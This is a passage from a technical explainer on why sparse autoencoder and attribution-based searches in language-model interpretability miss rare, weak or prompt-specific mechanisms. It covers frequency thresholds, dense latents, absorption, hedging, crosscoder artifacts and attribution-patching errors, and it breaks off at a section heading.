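In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or present with size 1. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss each time it occurs. With one latent, the SAE reconstructs the feature perfectly, so the loss is only the penalty *λ*, which is less than 1 here. Further latents for the same feature don't change the loss. The first latent for feature *i* therefore lowers the average loss by *pᵢ(1 − λ)*, where *pᵢ* is the feature's frequency. Since *1 − λ* is the same for every feature, the loss is lowest when the *N* most frequent features get one latent each and the rest get none.

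For example, suppose three features are active on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of tokens, with *λ* = 0.1 and two latents. The average loss is 0.012 if the latents represent the two most frequent features, and 0.020 if the second latent represents the rarest feature instead.

If features differ in size, a latent saves about *pa²*, as in the worked example, so a feature that is ten times rarer needs an effect about 3.2 times as large to produce the same saving. Michaud and colleagues assume that features are perpendicular and that each latent responds to only one. They acknowledge that real features and latents don't meet these assumptions, but accept them "for the sake of expedience".

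### London boroughs and a billion latents

The evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet fits this prediction. The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To check for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming it and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described each latent, and a person judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept. This method could undercount because it would miss a latent that ranked sixth or had a poor description.

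They then checked whether 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories had a latent: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which was about 12 million in the largest dictionary. When they adjusted for the number of live latents, the curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a latent were nearly the same for all three dictionaries.

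By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If 65% of its latents were dead, as in the largest dictionary, it would need almost three billion in total. The amount of training text would also have to grow in proportion if a feature must appear a certain number of times for an SAE to learn it.

The bank's audit feature is active on one token in 500,000. The bank team's dictionary had 100,000 latents, so a feature would need to be active on about one token in 100,000 to have an even chance of getting a latent. The audit feature is five times rarer than that, so the team was lucky to get a latent for audit notices. In a dictionary with a million live latents, the odds would be better than even. These estimates are rough because the rule is based on a single model and on concepts with one-word names.

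The frequency effect may also have two causes. Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on text much like the model's own training data, so a concept that was rare in the SAEs' data was rare in the model's too. Some missing latents may therefore correspond to concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet never represented clearly. That explanation is weaker for the boroughs, which the model evidently knew.

An SAE's rebuilt activations can still contain a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Latents for finance, inspections and official letters might likewise specify an audit. But someone searching the catalogue for "auditor" would find nothing, and switching off those three latents would affect every other text about finance, inspections or official letters.

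### Latents spent on common features

Some features need more than one latent. Models appear to represent the days of the week, for instance, as points around a circle, a curved arrangement that researchers call a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen. With more latents, each one covered a shorter arc, a pattern they call tiling.

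An SAE might therefore reduce its loss more by tiling a common feature more finely than by representing a rare one. To see when, suppose that the frequency of the *i*th most common feature falls as *i* to the power −(1 + *α*), and that the loss on a feature with *n* latents falls as *n* to the power −*β*. If *β* is larger than *α*, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If *β* is smaller, it grows more slowly, and the share of latents that represent a new feature approaches zero.

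In a simulation with *α* = 0.5, only the most common feature could benefit from extra latents. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, so about 97% of the latents went to a single feature. A short calculation gives roughly the same 3 million if *β* is 0.05, which is close to the value that Michaud and colleagues measured for spheres of six to eight dimensions. If the most common feature has frequency 1, its *n*th latent reduces the loss by about 0.05 × *n*⁻¹·⁰⁵, while a latent for the *i*th feature reduces it by *i*⁻¹·⁵. With *n* near 100 million, the two reductions are equal when *i* is about 2.9 million.

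Michaud and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice. Real features vary in strength as well as in their position on a curve. When the artificial data included such variation, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. They learned one latent for each end of each axis instead of tiling the shape.

Heavy tiling should also leave many latents pointing in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. In some of the SAEs, they found only 10 to 100 latents with an almost identical neighbour, and in the one they examined closely, every such neighbour was dead. An image model did have many near-identical latents, but these could be plain duplicates rather than evidence of tiling.

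Their estimate of *α* is also uncertain. They measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 from the activation frequencies of latents and inferred an *α* of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own formula the slope should equal −(1 + *α*), which would make *α* negative, and tiling could not take over if *α* were negative.

More recent work suggests that SAEs split curved features, though not as neatly as in the simulation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along one of these curves, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, so the curve matters to the computation.

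Ideally, either a small, fixed group of latents would cover the whole curve, or each latent would cover one stretch of it. The SAEs mixed the two solutions, splitting some values too finely and covering others several times. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. In artificial data, they could recover the curves afterwards by grouping latents according to which ones tended to activate together or exclude one another. Dilution makes a feature harder to recognise from any single latent, but it is not evidence that rare features lost their latents as a result.

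### Training on the right text

Frequency determines which features get latents, so one remedy is to change the frequencies. If a team could find the 1% of its text that contains all the audit notices, the audit feature would be active on two of every 10,000 tokens in that text, a hundred times its usual rate.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, built SAEs in this way. For physics, they started with about 9,200 tokens of papers, retrieved 13.9 million related tokens from a general web collection, and continued training an existing SAE on the retrieved text. Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by keyword, especially when they tested the SAE on physics text in a different format.

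To measure coverage, they listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output and counted how many physics tokens appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered noticeably more of the rare tokens than an SAE given extra training on general text. The test is indirect because a latent can represent a concept without promoting its name.

They also changed the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a large error on a rare token has little effect. The tilted loss is *(1/t) log(mean of e^(tL))*, where *L* is the loss on one token. As *t* grows, this approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. The average is 1.09, but the tilted loss with *t* = 1 is about 5.4, mostly because of the one bad token. In a small model trained on children's stories, tilting reduced the errors on rare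 tokens and slightly raised the average error. A rare feature with a small effect would still gain little, because the tilted loss gives extra weight to large errors.

In a practical test, researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its accuracy was 24.4% for the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. Removing gender-related latents raised this to 76.0% with a general SAE and 88.5% with a specialised one. But when the researchers retrained the classifier after the removal, the two results were nearly equal, at 89.0% and 89.5%.

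Specialisation made a bigger difference when the general dictionary was inadequate. The researchers kept only an eighth of its latents, to imitate a dictionary that lacks the relevant features. After retraining, accuracy for the worst group was 57.1% with the general SAE and 88.5% with the specialised one. But gender and profession are hardly rare concepts, so this test shows the value of filling gaps more than that of finding rare features.

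Like a search with handwritten prompts, the method works only if someone already suspects what to look for, because it needs a starting sample.

### Latents that are active all the time

A penalty on activity does not stop an SAE from giving latents to common features, as in the worked example. SAEs typically contain some latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and researchers have long suspected that these "dense" latents are training artifacts.

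*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tested this suspicion with an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers found all the latents active on more than 10% of tokens, removed those latents' directions from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. If training itself produced dense latents, the new SAE should have had plenty of them, but it had almost none. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of less active latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for two dictionary sizes.

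The researchers sorted many of the dense latents into six kinds:

| Kind | What the latents track | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Mostly early layers |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in this text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which regulate the model's confidence | Late layers |
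| Alphabet | The first letter of the next word | Final layer |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction of largest variance | Throughout |

Context-binding latents would confuse anyone who relied on top-activating examples. In one text, a pair of them switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another, between healthcare and a press conference. Strengthening one latent of such a pair moved the model's continuation towards the topic that the latent had tracked in that text. A judging model could nearly always tell which latent a continuation matched when it saw examples from the same text, but it found 53% to 80% of cases unclear when the examples came from other texts. The latents may therefore mark the current topic, although they could also represent some general property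 that nobody has identified.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a latent's activation cannot be negative. A quantity that moves both above and below its average needs one latent for each side. The balanced switch from the worked example could appear as such a pair, with one latent active in the "on" state and the other in the "off" state, so a researcher who studied only one of them would see half of the mechanism.

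The retraining test shows that something in the model's activations is dense, but not that each dense latent matches one feature of the model. The researchers explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. The test is still a good reason not to discard dense latents automatically, the way *ContextBench* discarded any latent active on more than 2% of tokens. Some newer training methods add a penalty to prevent dense latents from forming, which could remove real features before anyone sees them.

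### Absorption and hedging

An SAE can give a feature its own latent and still represent it wrongly. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) compares two such errors.

In absorption, a latent for a general feature fails to activate on some specific cases. A latent for American cities might activate on every city except New York and Detroit, which have latents of their own. The latent for words beginning with "sta", which did not activate on "state", looks like an example.

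Suppose that feature A means "American city" and feature B means "New York", so B occurs only when A does. Each has size 1, and their directions are perpendicular. A faithful SAE would have one latent for each feature and activate both for New York, at a penalty of 2*λ*. But the second latent could instead point halfway between A and B and represent both features on its own. Its activation would be √2, so the penalty would be only about 1.41*λ*, and the reconstruction would still be perfect. The first latent would then be off for New York. A design that counts active latents also favors this solution, since the number falls from two to one.

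The sparsity penalty causes absorption, which gets worse as the dictionary grows because more specific features get latents of their own. As with the "sta" latent, someone looking only at the activating examples would not see the gap.

Hedging is a different error that occurs when the SAE has too few latents. Suppose A occurs on 25% of tokens, B accompanies it on a fifth of those, and the SAE has only one latent. If the latent points exactly along A, the average squared error is 0.05, all of it from B. If the latent tilts about 13 degrees towards B, the average falls to 0.038, because the error falls more on tokens with both features than it rises on tokens with A alone. The best latent therefore contains about a quarter as much of B as of A. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on this case and found that proportion.

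The squared error causes hedging, so a stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent it in this example. Hedging also happens when features tend to exclude each other, but the latent then includes a negative amount of the missing feature. A stronger penalty can help if the two features have only a weak positive correlation.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 new latents and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. As a control, they gave an identical SAE the same extra training without new latents. They tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. All of them showed some hedging, but it was much more severe in those with 4,096 latents or fewer.

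In one case, a single added latent came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most had responded to "rel", an attribute web pages use mainly to link to style sheets.

Because of hedging, a feature that has no latent of its own may still be partly mixed into other latents. If the bank team's dictionary had no latent for audit notices, the latents for banks and formal letters might contain a little of the audit feature. Strengthening the latent for formal letters could then make the assistant slightly more cautious without the team knowing why.

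Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, but those latents then behave like a very narrow SAE, which increases hedging. Chanin and colleagues got better results on most tests by giving the narrow groups of latents less weight, although neither error disappeared.

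### The wrong number of active latents

Researchers must also choose how many latents may be active on a token, either directly or through the strength of the penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that setting this number too low produces the wrong latents, though many researchers treat it as a free choice between simplicity and accuracy.

Suppose that 4% of tokens have only feature A, 4% have only feature B and 2% have both, and that the SAE can use only one latent per token. Two correct latents leave an average squared error of 0.020, because one feature is lost whenever both occur. If each latent tilts about 13 degrees towards the other, the error falls to 0.015. The SAE has a latent for each feature, but mixing the features reduces the error because only one latent can be active at a time.

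Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first tested this with five artificial features, two of which were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. When the researchers allowed an SAE an average of two active latents, it learned all five features correctly. When they allowed a second SAE only 1.8, its latents for the other four features each took on some of the shared feature. The second SAE started from the correct solution, so training had moved it away from that solution.

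In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were active. When both were limited to five active latents, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73 and the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88, so a researcher comparing them by reconstruction error would reject the correct dictionary. Allowing too few active latents corrupted all of the latents, while allowing too many also caused mixing but left many of them correct.

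Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how similar the decoder directions are to one another, because mixed latents share components. In layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and classifiers that used a few latents also worked best at about 200 active latents. Many published SAEs allow fewer than 100. The measure is better at ruling out numbers that are clearly too low than at finding the best one, and there may be no single best number. With 750 active latents, some latents in Gemma seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

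### Shared concepts that looked new

Another error appeared when researchers used sparsity to compare two models. A base model, which only continues text, becomes a chat model through further training called fine-tuning. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of both models at once. Each of its latents has one activation but two decoder vectors, one for each model. If the base model's vector has shrunk to zero, the latent seems to represent something that fine-tuning added.

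In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways an L1 penalty can produce this result for a concept that both models share.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 5 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, with *λ* = 2. The penalty lowers each strength by *λ/2* = 1, so the crosscoder represents the concept with strength 4 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The concept then looks new in the chat model, although fine-tuning only strengthened it.

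The second problem is that a crosscoder can split a shared concept, representing it with a separate latent for each model instead of one latent for both. The L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the latents' vectors, so it is the same either way. Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents with identical directions, one apparently exclusive to the base model and the other to the chat model.

They tested the "chat-only" latents of a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they calculated the multiple of its contribution that best fit the base model's activations, and divided this by the multiple that best fit the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. They applied this test separately to the reconstructed activations and to the remaining error to distinguish splits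 from shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model failed the test.

The researchers confirmed the problem with a causal test. They ranked the latents by how exclusive they seemed to the chat model, judged by decoder vector length. They then added selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. With the L1 crosscoder, latents from the top half of the ranking brought the predictions no closer than those from the bottom half.

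Minder and colleagues then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active latents. A split now uses two of those latents instead of one, and nothing directly penalises the length of the vectors. On the first few words of a reply, the top half of the ranked latents closed 50% of the gap between the models, compared with 6% for the bottom half. Many of the latents responded to recognisable chat situations, such as a user stating something false or a request the model should refuse.

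The two crosscoders captured about the same amount of information, and using all the latents of either one closed 78% of the gap on the first few words. The L1 crosscoder's main fault was therefore the ranking of its latents. Ranking them by the new test instead gave results nearly as good as the BatchTopK crosscoder's. Neither crosscoder can show whether fine-tuning created a concept or only changed when the model uses it.

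### Does each design find only one shape of concept?

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that the encoder restricts what an SAE can find, whatever the penalty. They argue that a latent can represent a concept cleanly only if the region of activation space where the latent is active can match the concept's shape.

In standard and JumpReLU SAEs, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold. The region where it is active is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so both designs assume that such a boundary can separate a concept from all others. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active when it is among the *k* largest, so its region is a set of wedges spreading out from a point. This suits concepts that differ in direction. But *k* is the same for every token, so the design also assumes that every concept needs the same number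 of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues present this as an informal theorem and work out the geometry for each design. They then built SpaDE, an SAE for concepts that break both assumptions. Its latents respond to the distance between an activation and a learned reference point, and the number of active latents can vary.

The first test used clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. Some clusters lay close to the centre, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. For one of these, the best latents of the standard and JumpReLU SAEs had F1 scores of at most 0.5, compared with 1 for a cluster further out. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In the second test, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a concept's variance only when *k* was larger than the concept's number of dimensions, while the other designs adapted to each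 concept's dimensionality.

These tests contain exactly the shapes that should cause trouble according to the theory. The two-dimensional test probably exaggerates the problem, because flat boundaries separate clusters much more easily in hundreds of dimensions than in two. But SpaDE also did better in more realistic tests. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly, while the standard and JumpReLU SAEs did not. On an image model's activations for ten kinds of object, SpaDE's best latents were again the most accurate, though they were perfect for only a few kinds.

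All of these tests used concepts that exclude one another, such as noun and verb, but many features in a language model can be active together. The scores also measured how well a single latent matches a concept, so a concept spread across several latents would count as a failure even if the SAE had kept all the information. The evidence therefore supports the claim that an SAE's design affects which concepts get a clean latent of their own, which is narrower than what the theorem suggests.

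The shape of a simple switch should not be an obstacle, because a flat boundary separates its two states perfectly. A concept that occupies the middle of a neuron's range is harder, like the computer-chip stories in Haider and colleagues' experiment. Along that neuron's direction, any standard latent that is active for those stories and inactive for lower values will also be active for higher values.

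## Do scores based on causal effect avoid the problem?

Scores based on causal effect only partly avoid the problem. They can rank a weak signal that affects the model's output above a strong one that does not. But the fast estimates researchers usually use give some real causes a score near zero, and even an exact measurement gives zero to a mechanism that the chosen prompts do not trigger.

Ranking by effect looks like a solution because the size of a signal is a poor guide to its influence. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, a feature that accounted for about 5% of the variance was no less influential than one that accounted for over 50%. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mismatch in GPT-2. Pushing the activations by different amounts in random directions changed the model's prediction loss, but the size of the change correlated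 only weakly with the size of the push. The effect of a push could vary by a factor of up to 1,000 depending on its direction.

### Patching and ablation

Suppose researchers want to know which parts of a model make it complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares this prompt with a second one, "The Louvre is in". The researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for every component.

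Ablation is less precise than patching, which changes only what differs between the two prompts. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, which removes everything the component carries, including the fact that the text is in English.

Patching can go in either direction. In noising, researchers put an activation from the altered prompt into a normal run and see what breaks. In denoising, they put a normal activation into the altered run and see what recovers. Suppose component C works only if A and B both do. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so both get a high score. Denoising only one of them restores nothing, because the other is still wrong, so both score zero. If either A or B is enough for C, denoising finds both and noising misses them.

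The number of runs soon becomes impractical. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give the example of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

*estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g*

Here *a* is the component's activation on the original prompt, *a′* is its activation on the other prompt, and *g* is the gradient of the output score with respect to *a*, measured on the original prompt. If a neuron's activation changes from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 1.2. Estimating the effects of all components takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

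The formula assumes that the output responds linearly, an assumption that is more accurate for small changes than for large ones. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested about 2,500 SAE latents in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small. The estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 or higher.

The match between estimated and true effects can be much worse. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) estimated the effects of connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects, but they were still useful for ranking connections. On two of three tasks, ranking by these estimates was better than a slower, patching-based search at recovering circuits that people had found by hand.

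### How a real cause can score near zero

An attention head uses a function called softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens, the weight on the first is *1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)*, where *s* is the first token's score minus the second's. When *s* is large, the softmax is saturated, meaning the weight is almost exactly 1 and small changes in *s* barely affect it.

Suppose *s* is 8 on the original prompt and −2 on the other, and the output score changes one for one with the weight. Patching lowers the weight from 0.9997 to 0.12, a true effect of −0.88. But the gradient at the starting point is 0.000335. Multiplying it by the change of −10 in *s* gives an estimate of −0.003, about 260 times too small.

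Cancellation can also cause low scores. Suppose patching a component directly raises the output score by 10 but also causes a later layer to lower it by 9, so the true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the later layer's response by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

Attribution patching gives every component a score of zero, whatever the component does, if the output measure is KL divergence. Some researchers use KL divergence to measure how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. It is zero before any change and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum and the gradient there, which attribution patching uses to compute its scores, is zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task-specific measures, such as the difference between the scores of a right and a wrong answer.

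Backup components lower a head's score even when researchers measure its effect exactly. Some attention heads do little until researchers disable another head, and then take over its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A head that normally adds 2 to the model's score for the right answer would then appear to add only 0.6. They point out that an effect of this size is usually still visible. But if a backup were perfect, each head would score zero when tested alone, even though disabling both would make the model fail.

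### Two fixes from 2024

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed fixes for saturation and cancellation and named the combined method AtP\*. To fix saturation, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example above, this gives the correct answer of −0.88. Doing this for every attention head takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

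To reduce cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time, make a new estimate each time, and average the estimates' absolute values. Suppose the component in the cancellation example belongs to a 12-layer model. Blocking the layer that responds gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The method divides the total, 11, by one less than the number of layers, also 11, which gives 1. This equals the true effect only by coincidence, but the component no longer appears to have no effect.

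The researchers compared the estimates with true effects in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. On a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, recomputing the attention weights corrected the rankings of most of the attention components that the original method had ranked far too low. Blocking layers did the same for three important neurons. The direct effect was more than 5 times the total effect for one neuron and more than 12 times for another, as one would expect if the paths nearly cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have had some other cause. Blocking layers helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because paths that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

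Kramár and colleagues were mainly concerned with missed components because researchers can patch the highest-ranked components directly and discard those with no real effect, but a component with a low estimate would not be tested this way. They therefore also patched random groups of low-ranked components. If the output changes about as much whether or not a group includes a particular component, they can put a statistical upper bound on that component's effect.

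### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network's later response to a change, rather than from the part the change reaches first. Curvature measured at the component had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network, which was 2 to 66 times larger. To correct the estimate, they add half the network's curvature times the square of the change. This takes roughly three times as much computation as attribution patching.

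For large changes, they split the path between the two activations into steps and correct the estimate at each step. In the softmax example, the single correction improves the estimate only from −0.003 to −0.020, while five steps give −0.95, close to the true value of −0.88.

In tests on Pythia-410M, the error for attention heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with the 2024 method and 1.0% with the second-order correction. For neurons, measured before their nonlinearity, the errors were 35.2%, 33.8% and 11.7%. But the correction is not always reliable. When Pythia-410M had to work out which of two people received an object, a single correction raised the average error on the five most important heads from 22% to 47%, and it took several steps to bring it down to 18%. For factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%.

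One attention head in GPT-2 Small shows how a search can miss a component when its score misestimates the size of the component's effect. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John".

| Method | Head's score | Head's rank among 144 | Found among the true top 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (true effect) | 0.765 | 7th | 20 |
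| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27th | 19 |
| Attribution with the second-order correction | 0.404 | 12th | 20 |

Attribution patching underestimated this head's effect by a factor of 4.4 but still found 19 of the top 20 components. The top 20 come from activation patching, not from the circuit that people had worked out for this task. The one it missed must be this head, which matters more than 13 of those it found. Zhang and Wang also provide a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the original estimate. They suggest checking any component that scores above about 0.3, and this head scored 1.32.

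The rankings agreed less well over all heads. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.35 for the sentence task in Pythia-410M to 0.72 for factual questions in Gemma 2 2B. At these two values, attribution puts a random pair of heads in the right order about 68% and 86% of the time, respectively. Many of the mistakes probably involve heads with almost no effect, whose order hardly matters. The second-order correction changed these correlations by at most 0.015, so its benefit comes from moving a few important heads above the cutoff.

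Even an accurately measured effect is not always meaningful, since the latents that rank highest by exact ablation often do not recur in another SAE.

### Effects that the prompts do not trigger

Better estimates of the effect of patching cannot find a mechanism whose activations are the same on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the parts of the model that distinguish the two politicians, but not the parts that make it answer with a country. Those parts have the same activations on both prompts, so *a′ − a* is zero, and the estimated and true effects of patching are both zero.

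The same would happen if the bank's team patched between two customer letters without audit notices, because the audit latent would be inactive on both.

Measuring the wrong output has a similar result. With an audit notice in place, the team might measure whether the assistant is more likely to say "approve" than "decline". A mechanism that only adds warnings later in the answer would score zero.

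Averaging can hide an effect even when the prompts trigger it. Kramár and colleagues noticed a few components that mattered only for a particular name. Across the 120 prompt pairs in one of their tests, a component with an effect of 2 on one pair and none on the others would average 0.017, so it would rank well below a component with an effect of 0.1 on every pair. The right ranking depends on whether the researcher wants to explain typical behaviour or find exceptions.

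### Important neurons change from prompt to prompt

The problem extends beyond unusual mechanisms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it used attribution to select the top 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

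The task circuit covered a median of 89% of the components selected on an individual example when the components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, but only 4% when they were single neurons. Some of the neurons left out may have been selected because of estimation errors, and others may be real parts of a computation that varies with the wording. Removing the few neurons that did recur across examples generally did much more damage than removing an equal number of random neurons.

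Circuits made of the larger components were stable but barely specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did, compared with 29.4 points for neurons. The circuits of larger components were stable mainly because they contained the same general-purpose parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, including 14 blocks of neurons and one head that mostly attended to the start of the text. SAE latents, which Li and Subramani tested in Gemma 2 2B, behaved much like neurons.

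These results come from a method that averages gradients at several points between the two inputs. A second method, which replaces the gradient with a different signal, showed the same contrast between large components and neurons but selected different parts. The two methods' scores on the same example had a rank correlation of 0.36. For large components, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either circuit, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The choice of score therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

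### Training an SAE to favour effects

Researchers can also use effects earlier in the search, to select which latents an SAE keeps. Olmo and colleagues added a bonus to the score that a TopK SAE uses to select each active latent. The bonus is the product of the latent's activation, the size of the loss gradient along the latent's direction, and a large constant.

Suppose one latent has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.01, and another has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.5. If only one can be kept, an ordinary SAE keeps the first, but the new rule keeps the second because its estimated effect is ten times larger (0.5 compared with 0.05).

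The researchers tested this on the middle layers of GPT-2 Small. With 32 active latents per token, 34% of their SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% in an ordinary TopK SAE. Pushing the model's activations along a latent's direction also raised the probability of the words associated with that latent, on average by more than five times as much as in the TopK SAE. The strongest latents in the two SAEs had about the same effect, and the averages differed mostly because their SAE had fewer latents with no effect.

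This method helps with weak but influential features. It probably helps much less with rare ones, because training still minimises the average reconstruction error. The bank's audit feature, for example, would be active about 28 times in the roughly 14 million tokens of training text. The rule also favours latents that affect the model's prediction loss on those tokens, and these may not be the latents that affect the behaviour a researcher cares about.

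### Attribution graphs between latents

An attribution graph applies the same kind of estimate to the connections between SAE latents in different layers. Each connection is the gradient of a later latent's score with respect to an earlier latent's activation. The graph usually includes only the latents that are active on the original text, so it cannot show that a change would activate one that was inactive.

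Li (2026) tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. Setting one active latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that became active or inactive accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations.

These jumps can be large even when the cause is small. Suppose an SAE keeps only the two latents with the highest scores, and the top three scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the second latent drops from 3 to zero and the third jumps from zero to 2.9. An ordinary attribution graph would predict only that the second latent falls to 2.8.

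To solve this, Li predicts the change in every latent's score, including those of inactive latents, and then selects the highest scores again. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in predicting the next layer's latents from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

However, the improved graph was worse at predicting the model's output when Li tested it on sentences where the model had to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.285 with the improved graph, 0.146 with the ordinary one and 0.237 when predicting no change. Swapping one latent for another changes the SAE's description a lot, but the activation itself may have barely moved, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error offsets the swap. Many of the latents that the ordinary graph misses are therefore products of the SAE's cutoff, and researchers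 still have to intervene on the model itself to find out whether one matters to it.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, also ranks by downstream effect, but it ranks words instead of components. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the method. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer at the same token and all later ones, then average the result over 1,000 ordinary prompts. They can apply this average to any activation to list the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

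The lens scores the whole vocabulary, so researchers don't have to choose one output in advance. A concept that accounts for little of the activation can still rank high if it strongly affects what the model would go on to write. But the basic version covers only concepts that match a single token and measures a tendency to produce a word, so it could miss a mechanism that changes the model's behaviour in a way no single word describes.

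Averaging over ordinary prompts also favours connections that the model uses often. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, describes the lens as closer to a causal method than most ways of finding concepts are. It also calls the averaging crude and predicts that the lens will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there.

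## How can researchers tell what a search has missed?

Researchers cannot count the mechanisms a search has missed, because there is no complete list of the mechanisms in a working language model. They can measure recall only for mechanisms they planted or concepts that people have already labelled. Repeating the search or changing the ranking rule can reveal that a search missed something, but cannot show that it found every mechanism.

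### Training the same dictionary twice

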